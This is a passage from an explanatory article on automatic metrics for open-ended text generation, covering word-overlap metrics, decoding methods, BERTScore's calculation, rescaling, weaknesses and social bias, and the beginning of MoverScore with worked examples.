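# Embedding-based and reference-free metrics for open-ended text generation: BERTScore, MoverScore and MAUVE

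## Open-ended text, references and human ratings

An automatic metric for generated text assigns a machine-written text a score intended to reflect what readers would think of it. Researchers want such metrics because reading is slow. Lin's *ROUGE* cites an estimate that even a simple manual check of summaries at the scale of one research contest would take more than 3,000 hours. Older metrics count the words that a machine text shares with a human one. Newer ones compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. BERTScore matches the tokens of two texts by their vectors, MoverScore measures the minimum distance that one text's vectors must move to match the other's, and MAUVE compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones. All of these metrics have the most difficulty with writing that has no single right answer.

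### One sentence, many sequels

If ten translators put the sentence "The lighthouse keeper heard a knock at the door" into French, their versions will differ by a few words, whereas ten novelists asked to write the next sentence will agree on almost nothing.

The usual terms, directed and open-ended generation, come from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. In directed generation, the output is a constrained transformation of the input, as in translation or summarisation. In open-ended generation, such as telling a story or continuing a passage, the input restricts the output but still leaves a great deal of freedom. The boundary is not sharp, and papers place dialogue differently. Holtzman and colleagues put goal-oriented dialogue, such as booking a table, somewhere in between, while *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022)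 counts dialogue in general as open-ended.

Suppose a dataset holds one human continuation of the lighthouse sentence, the reference: "She opened it and saw her brother, wet to the skin." There are also three machine-written candidates, all good. The table shows how many of the reference's 11 words and 10 pairs of neighbouring words appear in each candidate.

| Candidate | Words matched | Word pairs matched |
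|---|---|---|
| She opened it and found her brother, soaked to the skin. | 9 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Nobody had crossed the causeway since the storm began. | 1 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| It was the wind again, she told the cat. | 3 of 11 | 0 of 10 |

The two standard word-overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, use counts of this kind. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. It multiplies the shares for runs of one to four words and penalizes candidates that are too short. ROUGE, which Lin built for summaries, instead computes the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. If there are several references, it uses the best match.

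In its basic form, BLEU gives the sentences about the causeway and the cat a score of zero because neither shares a word pair with the reference. Nothing is wrong with either sentence, but the one human writer in the dataset wrote about a brother. More references would help, and Lin recommended them for summaries because several good summaries may exist. However, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* that a limited number of references can hardly cover the range of acceptable answers to an open-ended task.

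Word overlap can also score a sentence with the wrong meaning as highly as one with the right meaning. Lin pointed out that if the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score on word pairs, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference.

### Tokens, vectors and cosine similarity

The table counts "found" and "saw", or "soaked" and "wet", as mismatches, although they mean nearly the same thing in the sentence. Word vectors are meant to capture this similarity.

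A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A metric uses a language model, called an encoder, to turn each token into an embedding, a vector that is typically several hundred numbers long. Older methods such as Word2Vec give every word one fixed embedding, so "light" has the same vector in "the light went out" and "a light supper". A contextual embedding depends on the surrounding words, so the two uses of "light" have different vectors. An encoder can also produce a single vector for a whole passage, which MAUVE requires.

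The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, because they point the same way and length doesn't affect the result.

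*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared word-overlap metrics and metrics built on Word2Vec-style embeddings with human judgements of dialogue replies, and reported weak or no correlation for all of them. The correlation was small and positive on casual Twitter conversations and absent on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. Those embeddings were not contextual, so the result does not count directly against BERTScore or MoverScore, but it does show that a metric can match synonyms and still have only one person's reply to compare with.

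### How a model chooses its words

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The decoding method is the rule for choosing the next token. Suppose that after "a knock at the" a model with a tiny vocabulary gives "door" a probability of 0.5, "window" 0.3, "hatch" 0.1, "gate" 0.06 and "moon" 0.04.

- Greedy decoding takes "door" every time. Beam search, a relative, keeps several partial texts in play and looks for the one with the highest probability overall.
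- Ancestral sampling, or pure sampling, draws from the full list, so "moon" appears about once in 25 draws.
- Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the likeliest tokens. With k = 3, "gate" and "moon" drop out.
- Nucleus sampling, the proposal of Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. At p = 0.75 the set is "door" and "window", which the method rescales to 0.625 and 0.375.

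The nucleus grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when few are, whereas k is fixed. Setting the temperature below 1 sharpens the whole distribution before sampling by shifting probability towards the most likely tokens.

The choice of decoding method can greatly affect the quality of generated text. Holtzman and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a news item about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. With pure sampling, it wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and quoted a professor whose remarks made no sense. The researchers attributed this incoherence to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often.

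The same model can write loops or gibberish depending on the decoding method, and a metric for open-ended text has to catch both. The "system" under test is therefore normally a model together with a decoding method. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) treat the pair as defining a probability distribution over texts, and their metric measures how far it lies from the distribution of human writing.

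### What the metric compares with

A paired-reference metric needs a human answer to the same input. For the lighthouse prompt, that is a next sentence written by a person. BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and MoverScore all work this way and can score each candidate individually.

A corpus metric compares a collection of human texts of the right sort with a collection of machine texts and returns a single score. MAUVE is the best-known example for text, and Pillutla and colleagues tested it with 5,000 generated continuations per system. The cat and causeway sentences don't lower the score by departing from one writer's idea, provided that human writers as a group produce sentences like them. Because the score describes the whole collection, it doesn't show whether a particular story is good.

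A no-reference metric uses only the candidate and sometimes its prompt or source. One example is generative perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts, is also a no-reference metric when it is given no human answer.

Papers use the term "reference-free" inconsistently. Pillutla and colleagues describe "reference-based" measures as a category of earlier work, unsuitable for open-ended generation, and distinguish MAUVE from them. Yet MAUVE needs human text to run. In their experiments, the human texts even continue the same prompts as the machine texts, although the calculation ignores which human text is paired with which machine text. Lan and colleagues list both MAUVE and Self-BLEU as metrics that need references, even though Self-BLEU measures diversity by comparing a system's outputs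 with one another. The label alone is therefore not a reliable guide to what human text, if any, a metric uses.

### Testing the metric itself

Researchers test a metric by checking whether its scores agree with human ratings of the same texts. Raters may score each text on a scale, often from 1 to 5, or say which of two texts they prefer. This test depends on reliable ratings, but Mei, Hsu and colleagues found in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that papers often omit the procedural details that reliability depends on.

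A metric's agreement with human ratings can be measured at two levels. Segment-level correlation measures whether the metric gives higher scores to the individual texts that people rate higher. System-level correlation measures whether the systems that people rate higher also get higher average scores from the metric. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single scores, so system-level correlations tend to be far higher. METEOR, a translation metric that matches stems and synonyms as well as exact words, reached a correlation of 0.964 with human judgement over whole collections of translations but at most 0.403 on single sentences. Such a metric is accurate enough for choosing between two systems but not for picking the best of five drafts.

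Three coefficients are in common use, and all run from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1:

- Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when metric scores are plotted against human ratings.
- Spearman's replaces both sets of scores by ranks and then does the same, so that only the order matters.
- Kendall's goes through every pair of items and subtracts the share that the metric and the raters order differently from the share that they order alike.

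Suppose people give four systems average ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Both orders are the same, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1, but Pearson is about 0.90 because the last score is well above the straight line through the first three. If the metric swaps the two middle systems, Spearman falls to 0.8 and Kendall to 0.67.

The number of items behind a coefficient also matters. Lin tested ROUGE with all three coefficients on systems' average scores, in one case for 12 summarisation systems with 149 rated summaries each. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which tested metrics for dialogue, had only four points at the system level, one for each of three dialogue models and one for human repliers. Four items can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a metric that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order right. The word-overlap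 metrics in that study did not rank the four correctly.

### Which metrics researchers use

Despite all this, researchers still use the older metrics. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of research on natural language generation (NLG). The team collected 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, used several language models to extract the evaluation methods, and analysed the 3,334 papers on the thirty most frequent tasks. About 95% of these used automatic metrics.

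BLEU appears in 81.5% of the translation papers, though its share there fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. More surprisingly, it is also the most common automatic metric in dialogue papers, even though the 2016 study found so little correlation on that task. Yang and colleagues counted 2,384 papers that used BLEU, 1,838 that used ROUGE, 886 that used BERTScore and 745 that used perplexity, apparently in the wider pool before it was cut to thirty tasks. BERTScore has thus added to the older metrics more than it has replaced them. Neither MoverScore nor MAUVE was among the ten most used metrics, the last of which appeared in 247 papers.

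Authors also seldom explain what a metric is supposed to measure. In a sample of 50 papers with 183 mentions of metrics, two annotators agreed that the paper named a criterion, such as fluency or diversity, for only 21% of the mentions, and for none of the mentions of BERTScore.

Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against human ratings. In a subset of papers that human annotators reviewed, the judges' ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

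The evidence that LLM judges are becoming more common is stronger than the evidence that human evaluation is declining. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found human evaluation in 34% to 42% of them every year since 2018, with no trend. They found LLM judges in 224 papers in 2025, far fewer than Yang and colleagues did, but they chose their search patterns to avoid false hits and regard their totals as a lower bound. Yang and colleagues' method lets in some papers that do not belong. Even in Yang and colleagues' data, the drop in human evaluation for 2025 is only just statistically significant, and papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation. Still, 38.6% of the papers in which Schmidtová and colleagues found an LLM judge reported no human evaluation.

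## BERTScore: matching tokens by their vectors

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) starts from an example of the weakness of word overlap. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore keeps the precision and recall of the older metrics but replaces exact matches with cosine similarities between contextual embeddings. It is a paired-reference metric that measures how close a candidate is in meaning to its reference. The name comes from BERT, a language model that Google trained to predict hidden words from the words on either side.

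### From two texts to one score

The calculation has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the reference into *m* vectors and the candidate into *n* vectors, one for each token.
2. The metric computes the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token, which fills a table of *m* × *n* numbers.
3. For each token in either text, it takes the highest similarity to any token in the other text.
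4. It averages these best matches over the candidate's tokens to get precision and over the reference's tokens to get recall, then combines the two into F1.

Suppose the reference is "She cried quietly", the candidate is "She wept", and each word is one token. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Candidate token | She | cried | quietly | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
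| wept | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Best match** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | |

Precision is the average of the right-hand column, (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. Recall is the average of the bottom row, (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.733, which is lower because nothing in the candidate corresponds closely to "quietly". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.787. Exact word matching would have given a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, since "She" is the only shared word. The two occurrences of "She" have a similarity of only 0.90 because the words around them differ.

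If *r*ᵢ stands for the vectors of the reference and *c*ⱼ for those of the candidate, the formulas are:

Recall: *R* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*r*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

Precision: *P* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*r*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

F1: *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

BERTScore matches tokens greedily. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, regardless of the other pairs, so several tokens can share one partner. MoverScore instead computes a soft alignment between the two whole texts. Word order affects BERTScore only through the encoder, which gives "dog" a different vector in "dog bites man" than in "man bites dog". When an input has several references, BERTScore compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score.

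### Weighting rare words

In the basic version, "the" counts as much as "lighthouse". Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf), a measure of how rare a token is. If *k* of the *M* references in a test set contain the token *w*, its weight is

idf(*w*) = −log(*k*/*M*)

With natural logarithms, a token that occurs in 900 of 1,000 references has a weight of 0.11, and one that occurs in two of them has a weight of 6.2. A small correction, adding one to the counts, takes care of tokens that occur in none. Weighted recall is then

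*R* = Σᵢ idf(*r*ᵢ) maxⱼ cos(*r*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(*r*ᵢ)

If "cried" and "quietly" each weigh four times as much as "She", recall in the example falls from 0.733 to 0.678, because the well-matched pronoun contributes less. The weights come from the references alone, so they are the same for every system being compared.

In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, the weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't help, and they left it out of their standard setting. The weights become inaccurate when the set of references is too small, according to the software's PyPI page, *BERTScore*.

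### Why raw scores look so high

Like cosine similarity, BERTScore can in principle take any value from −1 to 1, but in practice scores fall in a narrow range. With RoBERTa-large, a retrained variant of BERT and the default encoder for English, they often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to three of the metric's developers (Zhang, Kishore and Wu, *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned geometry of the embeddings may be responsible. If an encoder's vectors for unrelated tokens point in roughly similar directions, few cosines are near zero. The matching rule raises scores further because it uses only each token's best similarity. In the example, the six similarities average 0.54, but precision is 0.85 and recall is 0.73. A longer text gives each token in the other text more candidates, and so more chances of a high match.

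To find the bottom of the band, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and averaged the scores of the pairs. Such sentences have next to nothing in common, and BLEU gives them about zero. The paper puts the number of pairs at one million for each language and encoder, whereas the developers' note describes a million sentences grouped into half a million pairs. If *b* is the resulting baseline, the rescaled score is

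rescaled *X* = (*X* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A candidate that does no better than a random sentence now scores 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. With an illustrative baseline of 0.60, the F1 of 0.787 becomes 0.47. The software has separate baselines for precision, recall and F1, and it rescales F1 directly instead of recomputing it from the rescaled precision and recall.

On a set of German-to-English translations, rescaling lowered the average RoBERTa-large score from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a baseline of about 0.84. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, but because the formula is linear, it doesn't change the ranking of candidates or the correlation with human ratings.

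Readers who don't know the baseline can misjudge a raw score. *RECOM* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 85.3% to 86.6% for language models' answers to questions from Reddit. When the researchers compared the answers with replies to other, randomly chosen questions, the average was still 84.2%. With that figure as the baseline, the models' rescaled scores are only about 7% to 15%. The researchers recommend publishing this random-pairing score next to any BERTScore result. That seems sensible even for scores the software has already rescaled, since two texts from the same forum tend to be more alike in topic and style than two random web sentences.

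### Encoder, layer and length limit

BERTScore is really a family of metrics, one for each encoder and layer. An encoder passes its tokens through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every token's vector using the other tokens, and BERTScore can take its vectors from any of them. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders from four model families. To choose a layer for each, they used human ratings from the 2016 round of WMT, an annual conference that runs contests in machine translation. The ratings covered 560 translated sentences for each of six language pairs. (For the Chinese encoder, they used English-to-Chinese ratings from 2017.)

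Scores from layers in the middle or somewhat above it usually agreed best with the ratings, and agreement fell sharply in the last few layers. The selected layer was 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT, but 7 of 24 for XLNet-large. These settings are all tuned to translation, so another layer might suit dialogue or fiction better, but the paper has no data on that.

The choice of encoder makes a large difference. On German-to-English sentences from WMT's 2017 round, the Pearson correlation between F1 and human ratings ranged from 0.580 with the smaller XLNet to 0.747 with a RoBERTa-large further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the 2016 data, the smaller XLNet generally did better than the larger one, so larger encoders were not always better. The package's PyPI page lists about 130 supported encoders and recommends a version of DeBERTa,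 a later relative of BERT, for the best agreement with human judgments, but RoBERTa-large remains the default for English.

Scores from different encoders are not comparable, because each encoder's scores fall in their own range. Zhang and colleagues scored one system's English-to-German translations with a multilingual BERT and got an average F1 of 0.867. Another system's German-to-English translations, scored with a different encoder, averaged 0.943. After rescaling, the averages were 0.656 and 0.664, so nearly all of the apparent gap came from the encoders' baselines. Rescaling aligns the low ends of the ranges, but two encoders can still rank candidates differently.

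The same comparison shows how easily a paper can misreport its settings. The paper's text describes the second encoder as an English BERT, but the settings code in the footnote is for RoBERTa-large, which also fits how high the scores are. According to PyPI, researchers should report this code, which records the encoder, layer, weighting and software versions. The versions matter because a change in the software that splits text into tokens can alter the scores.

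Length is a more serious constraint for stories because BERT, RoBERTa and XLM accept at most 512 tokens, two of which mark the start and end. The software cuts off anything beyond the remaining 510, so a 2,000-word story is scored on roughly its first 400 words. The package's PyPI page suggests XLNet for longer inputs.

Recent work has tried newer and much larger models to produce the token vectors. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) computed BERTScore from every layer of BERT-style encoders and of decoders, the type of model that generates text, and compared the results with human judgements of automatic speech transcripts. The encoders did about as well as the best decoders despite having far fewer parameters. Versions of the decoder Qwen3 that its makers had adapted to produce embeddings generally did better than the original, mostly in the deepest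 layers. However, a speech transcript has one correct wording, so these results are weak evidence about which model would suit a story. A reimplementation of the metric, modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, uses ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, as its default encoder, but includes no test of whether its scores agree better with human judgements.

### Translations, captions and swapped words

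The main test used the 2018 round of WMT, with 149 translation systems and 14 translation directions. At the segment level, BERTScore's F1 agreed with human raters better than BLEU did in all 14. Some of the Kendall correlations were:

| Direction | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Czech to English | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| Turkish to English | 0.145 | 0.292 |
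| Chinese to English | 0.178 | 0.264 |
| English to German | 0.620 | 0.728 |

Leaving ties aside, a Kendall correlation of 0.550 means that BERTScore ordered about 78 of every 100 pairs of translations as the raters did, compared with 71 for BLEU. BERTScore uses human ratings only to choose a layer, yet it also did better than RUSE, a metric trained on ratings from earlier rounds, in all seven directions into English.

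BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU at the system level, because BLEU's correlations were already above 0.94 in most directions. The exception was Turkish to English, where BLEU's correlation was 0.657 and BERTScore's F1 reached only 0.499. Recall alone scored 0.054, and F1 with idf weighting scored 0.826. This comparison had only five systems, too few for a stable coefficient.

Zhang and colleagues also built 10,000 artificial systems by drawing each sentence at random from one of the real systems' outputs. On these, plain F1 rose to 0.760 and weighted F1 dropped to 0.453, reversing their earlier order. The Turkish figures are therefore poor evidence for or against any version of the metric.

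Another experiment tested how often each metric picked the system that people rated highest from 100 of these artificial systems. For German to English, F1 did so 82.4% of the time and BLEU 80.3%. For English to Turkish, F1 did so only 3.1% of the time, compared with 37.2% for precision alone. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) cites a later, large comparison of translation metrics by Kocmi and colleagues, in which BERTScore ranked in the middle of the field, though ahead of BLEU.

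Results on image captions were more uneven. The data came from twelve systems in a 2015 contest on COCO, a collection of photographs with about five human captions each. People had judged how often each system's captions were at least as good as a human's. BERTScore's Pearson correlation with these judgements was 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. Idf weighting raised the correlation for recall to 0.917. BLEU's correlation was −0.019. LEIC, a metric that is trained for this task and also uses the image, reached 0.939.

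Zhang and colleagues think the judges preferred captions that mention the main objects in the picture, which is close to what recall measures. Precision falls when a caption adds a correct detail that the human writers left out. The paper recommends F1 as the general default, but on these captions F1 would have missed most of the metric's agreement with people, and a researcher could not have known this without human ratings for the task.

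When Zhang and colleagues scored shortened versions of short texts, recall correlated more strongly than precision with ratings of preserved meaning (0.64 against 0.36), while precision correlated more strongly with ratings of grammar (0.47 against 0.29).

Precision still affects current comparisons of large language models, which often write at length. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of German public-sector tasks, found a correlation of −0.37 between BERTScore and the length of an answer relative to its reference. Surplus tokens have no close match in the reference, so they lower precision. The benchmark's top model overall, Mistral Large 3, ranked first on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore. The penalty may be justified if the task calls for a brief answer, but it is harder to defend in a story, where length is largely the writer's choice.

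In their last test, Zhang and colleagues used PAWS, a dataset that mixes paraphrases with sentence pairs that share every word but differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

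On ordinary pairs of Quora questions, BERTScore's F1 had an AUC of 0.761 and BLEU had 0.707. On the swapped pairs, BERTScore fell to 0.685 and BLEU to 0.527, barely above chance. The contextual vectors evidently carry some information about word order, but an AUC of 0.685 still means that a false paraphrase scores higher than a true one in nearly a third of comparisons.

None of these experiments tested open-ended text. A good translation has to say what the reference says, and a good caption has to do so more loosely, but a good continuation can say something different. Even a perfect measure of shared meaning would therefore give the lighthouse sentence about the causeway a low score. Better agreement with translators' ratings is no evidence that BERTScore gives better stories higher scores. To test that, researchers need ratings of stories and dialogue.

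### Errors that barely lower the score

Even when the reference makes the meaning clear, BERTScore penalizes some serious errors too lightly. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references, once by human rating and once by each metric. One reference says that a lack of knowledge of German is a big obstacle to finding work, but the translation replaces "German" with "English". People ranked this translation 558th, and BERTScore ranked it 131st. People ranked another translation, which replaced "Monday" with "Tuesday", 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th. BERTScore can also rank an accurate translation too low. People ranked a translation that turned "5ft 11in" into "1,80 metres" 124th, and BERTScore ranked it 551st.

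The formulas make such mistakes likely. "German" and "English" occur in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are close, and averaging dilutes the remaining difference. In a 20-token sentence, if one token's best match falls from 0.95 to 0.75, precision falls by just 0.01. Some errors even raise the score slightly, as when *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) changed "seven" coworkers to "eight". *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) studied translations of text that expresses feelings and found that BERTScore clearly penalized nonsense but did not adequately penalize replacing a word with its opposite.

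Hanna and Bojar examined this weakness more systematically. Their first dataset consists of German sentences, each with two good English translations and one or two bad ones. With one good translation as the reference, a metric passes if it scores the other good translation above every bad one. BERTScore passed 75.5% of the time and BLEU 36.2%. BERTScore passed every time on ambiguous words, where a mistake produces an obviously different word, but only 42.9% of the time on function words, which are grammatical words such as "or" and "not". In one function-word item, the good translations are "You're crazy, aren't you?" and "You're crazy, right?", and a bad one is "You're crazy, or?" Some categories have as few as five examples, so their percentages are rough.

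Hanna and Bojar's second dataset contains a faulty machine translation of each sentence, a human correction of that translation, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the correction above the faulty version at least 97% of the time for every type of error. Hanna and Bojar then made the correction the reference and compared the scores of the independent translation, which was right but worded differently, and the faulty one, which shared most of the reference's wording. BERTScore scored the independent translation higher 50% of the time or less, no better than chance, for every type of error except untranslated words, where the figure was 72.7%. BLEU did far worse, at under 13% in every category.

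BERTScore can detect errors when the style stays the same. In a third experiment, with corrected essays by learners of English, sentences with errors left in scored slightly lower on average than fully corrected ones. After rescaling, the averages were 0.812 with five errors left and 0.821 with none. In the translation data, two correct but independently written versions of a sentence averaged only 0.587. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but sentences with five errors and wording close to the reference scored well above correct sentences that were worded differently. Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing several candidates from one system. This is a problem for open-ended text, where two good answers differ far more than two good translations.

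More recent studies find much the same with current models. *MedMeta* (2026) asked language models to draw conclusions from medical studies, and in one condition gave them deliberately negated evidence. Gemini Flash 2.5 averaged 0.855 with the true evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence, while o4-mini averaged 0.835 and 0.840. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of models on Greek examinations, a completely wrong mathematics answer received a BERTScore of 0.70 and a score of 0 from an LLM judge. All of the models' average BERTScores lay between 64% and 71%, but on one of the two sets of examinations the judge's averages ranged from 31% for Llama-8B to 75% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers describe the judge as slightly lenient, but leniency would not explain such a large gap between two models.

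BERTScore can correlate well with human ratings and still give inflated scores. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested how well metrics measure whether a simplified legal sentence keeps its original meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings, but it scored 82% of the sentence pairs higher than people did. A researcher who used a fixed cut-off to accept simplifications would therefore accept many that don't keep the original meaning.

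### Social bias in the matches

An encoder also learns associations from its training text that have nothing to do with quality. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) measured how much these associations affect the scores of ten metrics. One reference in the study is "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk." Two candidates replace the second "the clerk" with "she" and "he". The reference doesn't give the clerk's gender, so both should get the same score. BERTScore gave 70.14 to "she" and 38.87 to "he", on a scale where 0 and 100 are the metric's lowest and highest scores in the dataset. The raw scores would be much closer together.

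The researchers built 396 such pairs for gender and smaller sets for race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. They defined bias as the average absolute difference between the two scores in a pair. Gender bias was 6.99 for BERTScore with RoBERTa-large and at most 1.23 for each of the five word-overlap metrics. This measure counts preferences in either direction; when the researchers counted only the net preference for stereotyped sentences, BERTScore's figure fell to 4.43, compared with 0.21 or less for the word-overlap metrics.

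The contrast is weaker for other attributes. On race, BERTScore's 2.59 was slightly below METEOR's 2.79. On age and socioeconomic status, the word-overlap metrics also showed sizeable differences, partly because the edits to those sentences changed more of the wording.

A different encoder can reduce the problem with little loss of agreement with human ratings. When the researchers replaced BERT-large with a version that others had trained on text with the gendered words swapped, BERTScore's gender bias fell from 4.39 to 2.09, while its average correlation with human ratings of translations fell only from 0.796 to 0.794. Adding small trainable modules to the smaller BERT, with the rest of the model unchanged, cut the bias from 8.73 to 4.21 with a similarly small loss. The researchers tried these remedies only for gender, and checked the modified metrics only on translation and summarisation.

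## MoverScore: the least cost of turning one text into another

Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) proposed MoverScore, a paired-reference metric that matches all tokens jointly, whereas BERTScore matches each token separately. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its tokens, and MoverScore computes the least cost of moving the candidate's weight onto the reference's tokens.

### Shipping weight between words

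MoverScore is based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of earth into another. Computing this distance is like solving a shipping problem in which warehouses hold stock, shops have placed orders, and each route has a price per unit. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that empties every warehouse and fills every order exactly.

*From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) applied this to text and called the result Word Mover's Distance. The words of one text are the warehouses and the words of the other are the shops. The price of a route is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two words' Word2Vec vectors, and each word's stock or order is its share of its text.

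"From Word Embeddings to Document Distances" compares "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" with "The President greets the press in Chicago". Without function words such as "the" and "in", each sentence has four words, each with a weight of a quarter. The sentences share none of these words, but the distance between them is only 1.07, compared with 1.63 between the second sentence and "The band gave a concert in Japan". The shorter "Obama speaks in Illinois" is 1.30 from the second sentence. Its three words have a weight of a third each, which must be spread over four words with a weight of a quarter each, so some of the weight goes to words that match less well.

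Kusner and colleagues tested Word Mover's Distance by classifying documents in eight collections according to their nearest neighbours. Its average error was 42% of the error with plain word counts. The comparison unfairly favoured Word Mover's Distance because they had not adjusted the word counts for document length. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (2021) made the adjustment and found much smaller gains, even on the collections where Word Mover's Distance still performed better.

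### Paying for the uncovered word

The example from the BERTScore section had the reference "She cried quietly" and the candidate "She wept". If the price of a route is one minus the similarity, the prices are:

| Candidate token (weight) | She (1/3) | cried (1/3) | quietly (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She (1/2) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| wept (1/2) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The cheapest plan has four shipments:

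| From | To | Weight | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | She | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| She | quietly | 1/6 | 0.70 | 0.117 |
| wept | cried | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| wept | quietly | 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The total cost is 0.300. After the candidate's "She" is matched to the reference's "She", a weight of one sixth is left over. The plan moves it to "quietly", although "cried" is nearer, because moving it to "cried" would mean moving more of the weight of "wept" to "quietly", which would raise the total to 0.333.

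Sending each candidate token's whole weight to its nearest partner costs 0.10/2 + 0.20/2 = 0.15, but sends no weight to "quietly". The full plan costs 0.15 more because it must also send weight there.

Kusner and colleagues proved that dropping either set of constraints gives a lower bound on the full distance, and that the best plan then matches every word to its nearest word in the other text. With equal token weights and these token distances, dropping the requirement that each reference token receive exactly its weight gives 0.15, which is one minus BERTScore's precision of 0.85. Dropping the requirement that each candidate token send exactly its weight instead gives 0.267, which is one minus BERTScore's recall of 0.733. In the classification tests, either bound did poorly on its own, but the larger of the two gave an average error of 45% of the word-count baseline's, almost as good as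 the full distance's 42%.

### Weights, layers and extra training

MoverScore replaces the Word2Vec vectors with contextual embeddings. Let *a*ᵢ be the weight of candidate token *i*, *b*ⱼ the weight of reference token *j*, *C*ᵢⱼ the distance between their vectors and *F*ᵢⱼ the amount that travels from *i* to *j*. The metric finds the non-negative amounts that minimise

Σᵢⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ

subject to two sets of constraints:

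Σⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ for every candidate token *i* (all of its weight leaves)

Σᵢ *F*ᵢⱼ = *b*ⱼ for every reference token *j* (its order is filled exactly)

The weights are proportional to inverse document frequency (idf), so a rare word without a close match increases the total distance more than an unmatched "the" does. The units can also be n-grams. The vector of a word pair is the idf-weighted sum of its two word vectors, and its weight is the sum of the two idf values, scaled so that all weights in the text add up to 1.

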